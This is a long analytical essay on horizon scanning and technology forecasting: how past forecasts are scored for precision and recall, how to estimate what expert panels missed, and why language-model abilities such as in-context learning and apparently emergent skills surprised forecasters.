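A list of signals compiled in one year cannot include those that first appear the next, so in 2010 a National Research Council committee proposed a persistent forecasting system that would keep collecting data and revising its forecasts. The system would draw on many sources, counter bias, change its structure as needed, compare new developments with historical ones and be easy to use. People would still take part, and the committee thought Delphi surveys particularly suitable because organisers could repeat them at intervals or when the data changed.

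For the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010), three groups at a one-day workshop each sketched a first version of a forecasting system. The committee's sponsor had not asked it to build one, so there are no scores for this system. The sponsor had commissioned an earlier system, X2, in 2007, but the National Academies, the council's parent body, found that X2 had not yet produced enough data for a meaningful analysis. A system of this kind would shorten the delay between a signal's appearance and its detection. If its operators kept every dated list, hits and misses would also be much easier to count.

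### Predicting links between ideas

Growth measures can detect a topic only after many researchers have started working on it. Other methods look for connections that nobody has made, an idea that *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) traces to the information scientist Don Swanson. If some papers show that A affects B and others show that B affects C, a computer can suggest that A affects C, even if nobody has written it.

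Swanson's best-known example, from 1986, linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow painfully. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that patients with Raynaud's had unusually viscous blood, but the two groups of researchers did not cite each other. A small trial later found that fish oil helped some patients. Swanson had found novelty of the third grade, a new combination of known parts, although a new use for fish oil is a modest category.

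Later researchers have turned the idea into a prediction task. They build a network in which each point is a concept and a line joins two concepts that appear in the same paper. A model uses the network from one year to predict which unconnected concepts will appear together in later papers. Gracia notes that Mario Krenn and colleagues have published open benchmarks for this task.

A related study of materials gives some idea of the accuracy. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a model on 3.3 million abstracts and used it to suggest thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity. According to Gracia, researchers were eight times more likely to study one of the model's top 50 candidates as a thermoelectric within five years than a random material. They were three times more likely to study a candidate than a material with a suitable electronic structure.

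The number of possible pairs is a serious problem, because a network of 10,000 concepts has about 50 million of them. Suppose that later papers join 5,000 pairs, and that a model flags 90% of these and only 1% of the rest. It would flag 4,500 pairs correctly and about 500,000 incorrectly, so its precision would be under 1%. Reading only the 50 highest-ranked pairs would be manageable but would miss most of the 5,000.

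Searching for new pairs of concepts can miss what makes a device new. A network linking concepts that appear in the same papers would have connected light and stimulated emission decades before anyone proposed the laser, but that pair leaves out the optical cavity the laser also needed.

A system called AUGUR tries to detect topics before they have names by looking for groups of existing topics whose researchers are starting to collaborate more quickly. Gracia reports that in a test on 1,408 computing topics that first appeared between 2000 and 2011, it reached precision of up to 86% and recall of up to 76%, with at most about two years' notice. Scores were lower in later years. AUGUR identifies only a cluster of parent topics, which the scorer matches to a new topic afterwards. A scanner could use a cluster such as "databases, websites and logic" to decide where to look, but not what to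 prepare for.

Analysts at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found a citation pattern that appeared, on average, more than five years before the papers announcing 21 major discoveries. They chose discoveries associated with major prizes, so the result does not show how often the pattern appears without a major discovery following it.

### Judging the lists against chance

Gracia, whose company has its own detector, tested some public methods on PubMed, a database of about 40 million records of medical publications. Each method chose 20 topics a year from 2017 to 2022, or 120 in all. A topic counted as taking off if its yearly number of records tripled within three years and reached at least 100. Only 1.4% of all tracked topics did so.

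| Method | Took off | Shrank by at least 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Largest topics | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |

Burst detection flags a topic when its rate of publication jumps to a higher level. It did far better than chance at finding topics that took off, while choosing the fastest-growing topics picked up many fads. Gracia's own detector scored 85 and 3, but he developed it already knowing the outcomes and has not published how it works. His six sealed lists of predictions, to be judged in 2029 and 2030, will be a much better test.

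Scanning methods are rarely tested against later results. Gracia found no company or public programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists. The closest academic study he found, by Khanbayov and Kurban, fixed its criteria using data from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on data from 2023 to 2025. Its precision was 27%, twice the base rate of 13.5%, and its recall was 63%.

Official labels are also slow to appear. Gracia's detector dates the rise of spatial transcriptomics, which maps gene activity across a tissue, to December 2018. The medical database added an official heading for it in January 2026, seven years later. The delay for long covid was one year. Indexers attach new headings to old papers, so a heading created in 2019 now appears on articles from 2006. A test on old data can therefore give a computer labels that horizon scanners didn't have at the time.

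Of the 63 topic names that Gracia's detector listed and that later took off, 56 had already appeared in an NIH grant, with a median lead of almost five years over the detector. The matching was automatic and nobody has checked it by hand, but it suggests that new topics appear in grant applications earlier than in papers.

### Language models and questions nobody asked

Governments are adding AI to their scans. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 and includes AI-enabled analysis among recent advances in method. It finds that early signals remain hard to interpret. The key technologies it identifies are advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering, all of which have had names for decades. Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, which contributed to the OECD survey, combined 64 public scans. Combining so many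 scans helps show where they agree, but an item that appears in only one is easily lost.

Language models could remove the need for keywords. A model can read a paper, describe what the work would let someone do, and match it with a paper that uses different words. It can also suggest ways to combine published work. It is hard to test on past cases whether this catches new categories, because the model's training data usually covers what happened next. A model trained in 2025, given only papers from 2012 and asked what to watch, may choose CRISPR because its training data shows how important gene editing became.

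Gracia made a similar mistake with much simpler software. One revision of his detector looked good until he found that its validation had used data up to 2025 to judge topics from 2021. Recent benchmarks such as PreScience and ForeSci separate past from future with strict cut-off dates, but Gracia points out that they still test predictions on a known past. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that "data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions" and proposes that people and software work together. Its method starts from an organisation's own papers and finds related clusters. This should help the organisation keep up with its own field, but is less likely to find something in an unrelated one.

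AI has improved much more clearly at answering questions somebody else has written. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. Their lead was 20 points in spring 2025.

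A forecasting question already specifies the category, a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. If someone in 1937 had asked whether a jet aircraft would fly before 1940, a good forecaster might have found the British patent and given a sensible probability. But the person who wrote the question would have done the horizon scanning. Scoring also differs, because forecasters are marked on every answer but nobody is penalized for failing to ask a question.

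IARPA later tried to connect the two tasks. *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes a plan to generate forecasting questions from indicators in papers and patents, and to involve more than 10,000 scientists and engineers in developing and resolving questions. Language models could now write such questions in bulk, and AI forecasters could answer them cheaply. This might let scanners keep much longer lists than a human panel can handle. But if they kept only the likely items, they would lose the strange ones, as analysts do when they strike implausible cells from a grid.

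### Work that leaves no trail

All these searches depend on documents, which can appear long after the work. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the first filing. Some inventions also leave little trace in scientific papers. Rotolo and colleagues note that smartphones needed no major scientific advance, because most of the technologies in them already existed. A search of papers published before 2007 could have found progress in touchscreens and batteries without finding the iPhone, which Apple kept secret until it announced the phone.

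If an AI company discovers a new ability in an unreleased model and publishes nothing until the release, a search of the literature gives no advance warning. Better software would not help, just as it would not have helped the 1937 panel find the rocket research it missed.

Occasionally, a lack of new publications is a sign that research has become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Flyorov would not have noticed a gap if the research had been secret from the start, but physicists had published openly on fission in 1939.

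## Measuring what past forecasts got right and what they missed

The 1937 report named 13 inventions and the first conservation scan named 15 issues, too few to give a reliable success rate. Several researchers have therefore pooled dozens or hundreds of old forecasts and checked them against what happened. Most studied forecasts rather than scans, because forecasts come with dates, which makes them easier to grade. Their studies are still the best evidence on how often people who name a future technology are right.

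### How often forecasts come true

In 1967 Herman Kahn, the RAND scenario writer, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of them good and timely. Albright sorted the innovations into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computers and communication had come true, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

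Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. If "very likely" means four chances in five, about 80 of the 100 items on their list should have arrived, but fewer did. They were right about two-way pocket phones but wrong about artificial moons to light large areas at night.

Albright thinks the computing forecasts did well because, by 1967, computers had visibly been getting more capable and cheaper for years. Kahn and Wiener only had to assume that this would continue. There was no similar trend for artificial moons.

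Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, found the same pattern in army technology. They extracted 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published around the 1990s, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists then scored each prediction from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for predictions about sensing, computing and communication, and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

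Their rule for success was generous. A technology counted if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale or tried one out in the field. The rule also had no earliest date, so a prediction could succeed by describing something that already existed. One of the 81 predictions was a precision-guided mortar round, but the Swedish army had since the mid-1990s been buying a mortar round that steered itself onto tanks, several years before the prediction appeared.

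A stricter rule gives much lower scores. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period in either direction, so a prediction made in 1990 for the year 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

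*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used the same rule in a larger study of forecasts at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, chose 17 documents on subjects from space to population. Mullins dropped one that only quoted other people's forecasts and extracted 769 forecasts from the rest. Of these, 761 were specific enough to assess, but the researchers could establish what had happened for only 435. By the 30% rule, 152 of those (35%) succeeded.

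| Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations for 1967–2000 | A panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
| 81 army technologies for 2020 | A tested system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% (average mark) |
| Technology, up to 10 years ahead | It arrived within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% |
| Technology, 11 or more years ahead | It arrived within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
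| 435 on mixed subjects, 10 or more years ahead | It arrived within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |

The rates range from 14% to 76% partly because the rules differ so much. Under the 30% rule, something predicted for 20 years ahead that arrives after 13 years is a failure, but Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a success.

For horizon scanning, predicting whether a technology will arrive matters more than predicting when. Mullins excluded 12 forecasts with very large timing errors before running statistical tests. Of the remaining 423, 236 (56%) came true at some point. This is closer to precision as a scanner would measure it, although a forecast hardly counts as a hit if the technology arrives 20 years late.

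### Which methods did best

Mullins also compared forecasting methods and found that forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, computer models 38%, scenarios 30% and expert opinion 16%. For expert opinion, the results do not support one of the study's headline findings, that every method beats an uninformed guess. Mullins estimated that a random guesser would have been right 21% of the time, while the experts were right 17% of the time in the sample without the outliers. The statistical test did not show that the experts were clearly worse than the guesser, but that is not evidence that they were better.

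The guesser is also an odd baseline. In Mullins's model, it picks a date at random from the next 36 years for an event that happens within 59 years. Because the model assumes the event will happen, the guesser can only be wrong about the date. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, does not find the model convincing either.

Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single document, the Delphi study that Gordon and Helmer published at RAND in 1964, so the results don't justify concluding that experts are worse than chance. Some of the study's predictions are also hard to interpret. For example, its experts expected that by 1984 the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon that a soldier could carry, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The researchers suspected that they had misunderstood what the experts meant.

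Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. That would favor expert panels for horizon scanning, where the main question is whether something will happen. But in Mullins's sample, only about a third of the events that experts predicted had happened at all, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from numerical trends. This weakens the earlier finding but isn't enough to overturn it, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one Delphi study.

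The ranking is least helpful for finding new categories. Trend analysis needs a series of past measurements, and there are none for something that does not yet exist. The three documents in Mullins's study that used trend analysis dealt with space technology, agriculture and the growth of cities. A forecaster who sticks to subjects like these will be right more often, but will be just as surprised by anything outside them.

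### What a success rate leaves out

All four studies start with past forecasts and count how many came true. This measures precision but gives almost no information about recall, the share of actual developments that someone had forecast. A forecaster can score 100% on precision with a single safe prediction.

The army forecasts received an average mark of 0.76 on 81 predictions, equivalent to about 62 successes. That would be 62% of the important army technologies that arrived over the period if there were 100 of them, but only about 10% if there were 600. The study doesn't show which figure is closer. Kott and Perconti call the lack of any analysis of missed technologies a "far more profound limitation" than the vagueness of old predictions, and say the rest of the field shares it. They consider failing to predict a technology just as serious as predicting one that never comes.

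We can probably also learn less from these studies about unfamiliar technologies than about familiar ones. A prediction has to be precise to be graded, and the first people to describe a new kind of technology often lack the words for it. The 1964 prediction of a central data store with "wide access" is vague partly because nobody yet had the internet to refer to. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague to judge. Mullins could not verify 43% of the assessable forecasts, for lack of time or information. If predictions about unfamiliar technologies are more likely to be excluded or left unverified, even the precision figures apply mainly to familiar ones.

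The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the European Union's foreign policy research agency, reviewed old predictions in *What we got wrong*. It explicitly set aside events forecasters had missed, such as the Arab Spring and Brexit, and looked only at expected events that did not happen. It sensibly attributed these errors to forecasters assuming that tomorrow will resemble today, extending a recent trend in a straight line, or letting fear and hope guide them.

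EUISS concludes that people have less trouble thinking up new developments than predicting how humans will respond to them. That may be true, but its review can't establish this because it left out the developments that nobody thought up. The one exception is women's later role in the workforce, which EUISS says no futurist foresaw, and which is as large a miss as any in the review.

A prediction that seems like a false alarm may just be early. In its review, EUISS counted machine translation as a failed prediction because computers lacked humour, context and cultural awareness. Language models have since made that verdict look premature.

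### Starting from what arrived

To measure recall, a researcher has to work in the other direction, from arrivals back to the lists:

1. Somebody who has not read the old scans lists the new capability categories that arrived in a field over, say, 20 years, all at the same level of detail.
2. The same person dates each arrival by a rule chosen in advance, such as the first use outside a laboratory.
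3. The researcher mixes in some decoys, which are plausible categories that never arrived.
4. Other people search the old scans for every item on the combined list, including the suggestions that scanners rejected.
5. Recall is the share of real arrivals that they find with enough lead time to be useful.

The decoys test whether searchers match too generously. If they find a match for 60% of the real arrivals and 50% of the decoys, the old scans were probably so broad that almost anything would fit. Some searchers will recognise a decoy as something that never happened, but they still have to point to a passage that describes it.

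For the army forecasts, the researcher might begin with the weapons that soldiers faced between 2000 and 2020, including the shop-bought quadcopters that Islamic State used to drop grenades on Iraqi troops around Mosul in 2016 and 2017. The searchers would then look for each weapon in everything that forecasters had published in the 1990s. A search that found nothing would be as informative as one that succeeded, because somebody could then check whether hobbyists or engineers had the idea at the time. That check would separate the second grade of novelty, where specialists knew of the idea, from the third, where nobody on record did.

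The first step is the hardest. A list made from memory will be short and will favour technologies that got a lot of attention, which scanners were also more likely to notice. The list also needs to be fairly long, because with 40 arrivals and a recall of 50%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

Nobody appears to have published a study like this for a general technology scan. The nearest examples come from medicine, where people other than the scanners keep lists of what arrived. One is the study of European drug licences, which put recall between 63% and 100%.

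Simpson and colleagues assessed an early-warning system for health technology the way doctors assess a diagnostic test. Its sensitivity (recall) was 71%, and its positive predictive value (precision) was 14%. For every 100 technologies the scanners prioritised, about 14 turned out to matter, and the scanners had passed over about six others that also did. This suggests that they sensibly preferred false alarms to misses. But the figures only measure how well they chose among topics they had already found, so a technology that none of them had heard of could not count as a miss.

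*Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity* (Packer, Fung and Stevens, 2012) came closer to the right design because it used outside records. It tested whether England's National Horizon Scanning Centre had identified new drugs, and how it filtered them, by checking the centre's work against databases kept by its users and by collaborators abroad. But scanners in different countries tend to watch the same companies and trials, so this check would not reveal a drug that all of them overlooked. The study also covers only drugs, which are unusually easy to track.

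A wider test in medicine would compare the health technologies that were predicted with those that arrived. Doos, Packer and colleagues (2017), in *Past speculations of future health technologies*, catalogued the technologies predicted in 15 studies published between 1986 and 2010, and classified them by type, purpose and clinical use. Somebody would still have to compile an independent list of the technologies that arrived and look for each one in the catalogue.

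Recall is easier to measure for disease outbreaks, because researchers can compare detections with a separate record of confirmed cases. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* combines studies of systems that watch for outbreaks. On average, the systems detected 64% of true events, with a plausible range of 37% to 85% and large differences between settings. When there was no event, they correctly raised no alarm 97% of the time, a figure horizon scanners cannot calculate for their own work. These systems look for known kinds of illness in a constant flow of data and still miss about a third of events, so it would be surprising if technology scanners missed a smaller share.

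### Estimating what one panel left out

A scanner can estimate some of what a panel missed, before any of it arrives, by checking how often panellists suggest the same topics. If nearly every suggestion is different, there are likely to be many more topics that nobody has suggested, but if the panellists all suggest the same few, they have probably run out of topics.

Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good put this idea into a formula while they were breaking German naval codes in the Second World War:

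chance that the next submission is new ≈ topics named exactly once ÷ all submissions

Suppose a panel makes 120 submissions, and 45 of them name a topic that nobody else named. The chance that the next submission will name a new topic is about 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%.

Of the 120 submissions, 45 raised a topic that appeared in none of the other 119, so each of these would have been new to a panel that had heard all the others. The next submission has about the same chance, 45 in 120, of raising a new topic, provided that it comes from the same sort of person.

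In their first check for duplicates, the organisers of the 2026 conservation scan found that 86 of the 90 eligible submissions named a topic that nobody else had named, so the formula gives a 96% chance that the next submission would also have been new. This is probably too high, because each panellist was trying to send something the others would not know. Still, people like the panellists could have suggested many more topics, and a different panel would probably have produced a very different list.

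The estimate gives the chance that the next suggestion is new, but not how many topics the panel missed, which could be 20 or 2,000. It also depends on how broadly the organisers define a topic. If the organisers of the invented panel fold 30 of the 45 lone topics into broader headings that other people had used, the estimate drops from 37.5% to 12.5%, even though the suggestions are the same. A topic may also be new only because it is too trivial for anyone else to have suggested it.

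Scanners could calculate this figure with very little effort if they kept the raw submissions. The estimate depends on the number of topics that only one person named, so an organiser who discards those topics, as some Delphi organisers might, can no longer calculate it.

### Estimating what two panels left out

With two panels, a scanner can estimate the total number of topics using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. They catch 30 fish in a pond, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 24 fish and find that 12 have marks. Half of the second catch is marked, so the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the pond, which would put the total at about 60.

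Topics take the place of fish. If one panel lists 30 topics, another lists 24, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimate is:

total topics ≈ 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

The two panels listed 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different topics between them, so about 18 of the estimated 60 are on neither list. The calculation also gives a rough measure of recall without a list of arrivals. The first panel found 50% of the topics, the second 40%, and the two together 70%. This is recall of topics that could have been listed, many of which may never arrive.

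The formula assumes that the panels work independently and that every topic is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Panellists read the same journals, go to the same conferences and hear about the same start-ups, so both panels tend to find the well-publicised topics and miss the obscure ones. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if they searched independently, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate is too low.

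Suppose there are really 140 topics. Forty are well publicised, and each panel has a 50% chance of listing any one of them. The other 100 are obscure, and each panel has a 10% chance of listing any one of those. On average:

| | Panel A lists | Panel B lists | Both list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 well-publicised topics | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 obscure topics | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All 140 topics | 30 | 30 | 11 |

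The formula gives 30 × 30 ÷ 11, or about 82 topics. The panels have listed 49 between them, so the scanner would conclude that about 33 are missing, when 91 are. If both panels had been unable to identify any of the obscure topics, the estimate would have been 40, and the scanner would have had no indication that another 100 existed.

The 70% agreement between the Singaporean and Canadian health agencies would likewise produce a low capture–recapture estimate of what they missed, even if they had simply read the same things.

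The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the panels' lists overlap less than chance would predict, as they may when one panel consists of doctors and the other of engineers, or if the panels use different names for the same topic and the scanner fails to match them. For panels drawn from the same professional circle, though, the shared blind spot is the bigger worry. It is probably best to treat the result as a minimum and to choose a second panel as unlike the first as possible.

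Both methods estimate what more people of the same kind would say if asked. *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* uses the word "silence" for a search that fails to retrieve relevant text from a database, and a panel's failure to mention a topic that some available expert knows is much the same. A category that nobody has conceived adds nothing to either estimate, because it has no chance of appearing in the next submission. In 1937 an organiser could have recruited every physicist, and the laser would not have appeared on any of their lists. The formulas can therefore help with surprises of the second grade, but they cannot count those of the third and fourth.

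### Judging forecasts by the decisions they improve

A 2010 National Research Council committee judged forecasts by whether people make better decisions with them than without them. Counting what forecasts got right and missed matters less by that standard. EUISS similarly describes foresight as a creative exercise that can be useful without being fully accurate.

Judging forecasts by the useful action they prompt has real advantages. A warning can lead a government to fix a real weakness even if it proves inaccurate, and an accurate warning is worthless if nobody acts on it. This test also suits technologies whose date nobody can predict, because a cheap precaution may be worth taking anyway.

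However, it does not help with categories missing from the list, as the earlier example of the invented team shows. That team listed 20 categories and had 8 hits, 12 false alarms and 8 misses. If preparing for each listed category costs £2 million and being prepared for one that arrives saves £10 million, acting on the list costs £40 million and saves £80 million. The government is then £40 million better off than it would have been with no list.

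Suppose one of the eight misses does £1 billion of damage. The list is still worth £40 million, because the damage would have happened without the list too. The scan was a success by the committee's standard, even though the government suffered the disaster it set up the scan to avoid. Comparing a forecast with having no forecast leaves out misses, as a precision score does.

A list can even leave officials less prepared for a category that is not on it, because they may move money and staff from general defences to the named threats, or assume that a long list is complete. Kott and Perconti go further, saying that a misleading forecast is worse than none.

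The committee's supporters could reply that preparing for a named threat often helps with an unnamed one. The World Health Organization tried to apply this idea in 2018 by adding "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown germ, to its list of diseases that most needed research. Covid-19 arrived less than two years later, but the first vaccines owed more to earlier research on named diseases, including MERS, than to the placeholder. That research carried over to Covid-19, which is also caused by a coronavirus and is closely related to MERS. It is less clear that preparing for a list of familiar technologies would help with one that works in a completely different way.

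A fairer test compares a scan with other uses of the same money. The £40 million that the hypothetical government spent on 20 named categories could have paid for laboratories and trained staff able to respond to whatever appeared. If they had cut the £1 billion loss by even a tenth, they would have saved more than the list did.

In practice nobody can make this calculation in advance, and it is hard to make afterwards. The committee concedes that it takes hindsight to know whether a decision was good. Even with hindsight, the government has to guess what would have happened without the scan. The committee recommends that decision-makers look for credible data and suitable experts, since these make a good decision more likely. It adds that some of the best experts may not have well-advertised credentials. This is good advice but hard to follow, since the obvious expert on atomic power in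 1937 was Rutherford rather than Szilard.

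## Why new abilities of language models surprised forecasters

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and governments responded with national AI strategies and international talks on the risks. The Government Office for Science, in an article for techUK, calls the release and the surge of interest that followed a reasonable example of technology surprise. It is a good case to study because AI researchers had already recorded their expectations in surveys and in papers from AI companies.

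### Who was surprised

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained to predict the next fragment of a text. Little of the technology was new when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company had given outside developers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020, and had published a method for training models to follow instructions in early 2022. But few people outside the industry had used a language model. In its first set of AI scenarios, the Government Office for Science noted that millions of people could suddenly use such tools in simple language, without writing code. ChatGPT's release mainly fits one of the office's three routes to technology surprise, the rapid adoption of an existing technology.

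Horizon scans seldom give dates, so surveys are a better record of what specialists expected. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 that asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to reach 32 milestones, including several language tasks.

| Milestone | Median forecast, in years from 2016 |
|---|---|
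| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 8 |
| Handle phone banking as well as a human operator | 8.2 |
| Write simple algorithms in the programming language Python | 8.2 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 9.8 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 33 |

ChatGPT could write a decent school essay and simple Python code about six and a half years after the survey. The researchers had named both tasks but expected them to take a few years longer, so only the timing was a surprise.

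The survey has no milestone for a single model that can write the essay, write the code and answer the bank's customers without separate training for each. Grace and colleagues called their milestones "narrow". Their only broader question was when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave an even chance of this within 45 years. They did ask about general skill in games, including a system that could play a randomly chosen computer game after less than ten minutes' practice, so they had thought of generality but not of a general language model. They developed the questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers, which suggests that few people in the field were thinking of one either.

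For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked 296 researchers about 18 of the milestones again, mostly in autumn 2019, a few months before GPT-3. Researchers now expected 13 of the 18 sooner than in 2016. The forecast for a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034 (the first date is later than in the table because Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 answers by a new method). They suggest that the respondents had noticed recent progress in language from the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. But the forecast for machines that could do almost all paid work hardly moved, from 2058 to 2060. The researchers used the progress they had noticed to revise the dates of tasks they already had in mind.

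Some insiders had a better idea of what was coming. Fortune (2026) quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that language systems worked much better if nobody built linguistic knowledge into them, and that they ended up with plenty of it anyway. This helps explain why one model can do so many things, but it doesn't predict which things. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, went further in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, published in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. They expected to be surprised by new capabilities but could not say which ones, and they warned that the people who make and use a model may not know about most of its capabilities, including harmful ones.

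### Which grade of novelty

The grade depends on how broadly the category is defined. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a machine that could hold a conversation on any subject, and science fiction is full of such machines. Defined that broadly, the category already had a name and only the date was unknown, which is the first grade. But nobody could have prepared for much from so broad a description.

A more useful category would be "a text predictor that performs language tasks nobody trained it for". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) traces this use of models to papers from 2018 and 2019, though GPT-3 made it popular. By 2022 anyone who read the field's leading papers knew about it, so the release of ChatGPT was a surprise of the second grade for a government. Software that counts publications could probably have flagged language models as a growing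 field by then, but the counts would not have shown what the models could do.

A scan in 2016 would have been harder, because the transformer did not exist yet and every paper on Wei and colleagues' list was published later. A general-purpose text predictor would then have belonged in the third grade, or in the fourth if the transformer counts as a discovery.

### What a scaling law predicts

Before each fragment of text, a language model gives a probability to every fragment that could come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that did come next, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. The average penalty over a large body of text is the model's loss. A scaling law is an equation that relates the loss to the resources that went into training. A simple version is:

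loss = (c ÷ N)^a

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and researchers estimate the constants c and a from smaller models. If a is 0.08, which is close to early published values, a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 17% lower. Similar equations cover training data and computing power. Ganguli and colleagues compare parameters, data and computing power to ingredients in a chemical reaction, because a shortage of one limits what the others can do. These equations are very good by the standards of forecasting, and Wei and colleagues report that they have held while scale grew more than ten-million-fold.

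But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any single task is a tiny part of that text. Suppose one fragment in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that learns to do sums perfectly might cut its loss on those fragments from 4 to 0. If its overall loss is about 2, this lowers it by 0.0004, or 0.02%, which is too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues make a similar point using the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than a particular day's.

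Companies could therefore be confident that a larger model would be better without knowing what it would be better at. Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws made large models a safer investment, which encouraged companies to build them quickly. As a result, abilities that people could not predict arrived sooner.

### Learning a task from the prompt

GPT-3's best-known ability was to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. A user might type three film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a fourth with no label, and the model would supply the missing label. Its parameters did not change in the process. OpenAI had trained it only to continue text, and users could try any task they could write down.

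The ability to do some of these tasks seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Ganguli and colleagues report that when models were asked to add three-digit numbers, those with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full GPT-3, with 175 billion, got 80%. A forecaster who had tested only the small models would probably have concluded that language models can't add three-digit numbers.

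GPT-3's developers made a milder version of Rutherford's mistake when they tested the model on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance. The developers had measured correctly, but they then looked for a reason why the approach would not work. They suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault, and proposed building a different kind of model. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM, a later Google model of the same general design, beat chance once it had 540 billion parameters.

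Other abilities went unnoticed because nobody had written prompts that brought them out. Language models solve more multi-step problems when the examples in the prompt show the working as well as the answer. Wei and colleagues found that this helps only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so a researcher who tried it on a small model would have dropped the idea. Models of GPT-3's size had been in use for more than a year before researchers described the technique.

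A product built for one purpose can still have all the abilities of the model it runs on. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any subject with the right inputs.

### Sudden abilities or harsh marking

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and they list dozens of examples. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extending results from small models. This worried people concerned with safety, since a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

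Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. If a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing it is roughly the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself ten times:

success on the whole task ≈ (success on each step)^10

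| Success on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The skill in the first column rises by 15 points each time. A researcher who counts wrong steps sees steady progress, while one who marks the whole task right or wrong sees almost no progress and then a jump from 11% to 60%. Small tests make the jump look sharper, because a model that solves 1.3% of problems has about an even chance of scoring zero on a test of 50. The formula assumes that a mistake on one step does not make a mistake on the next more likely. This is not quite true, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the formula fits the published results fairly well.

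"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that many apparent jumps in ability come from how tests are scored. On arithmetic tests of GPT-3 models, counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers showed gradual improvement with model size rather than a jump. Even with all-or-nothing marking, testing on many more problems showed that the smallest model in the family did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests, over 92% of reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Equally harsh marking also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

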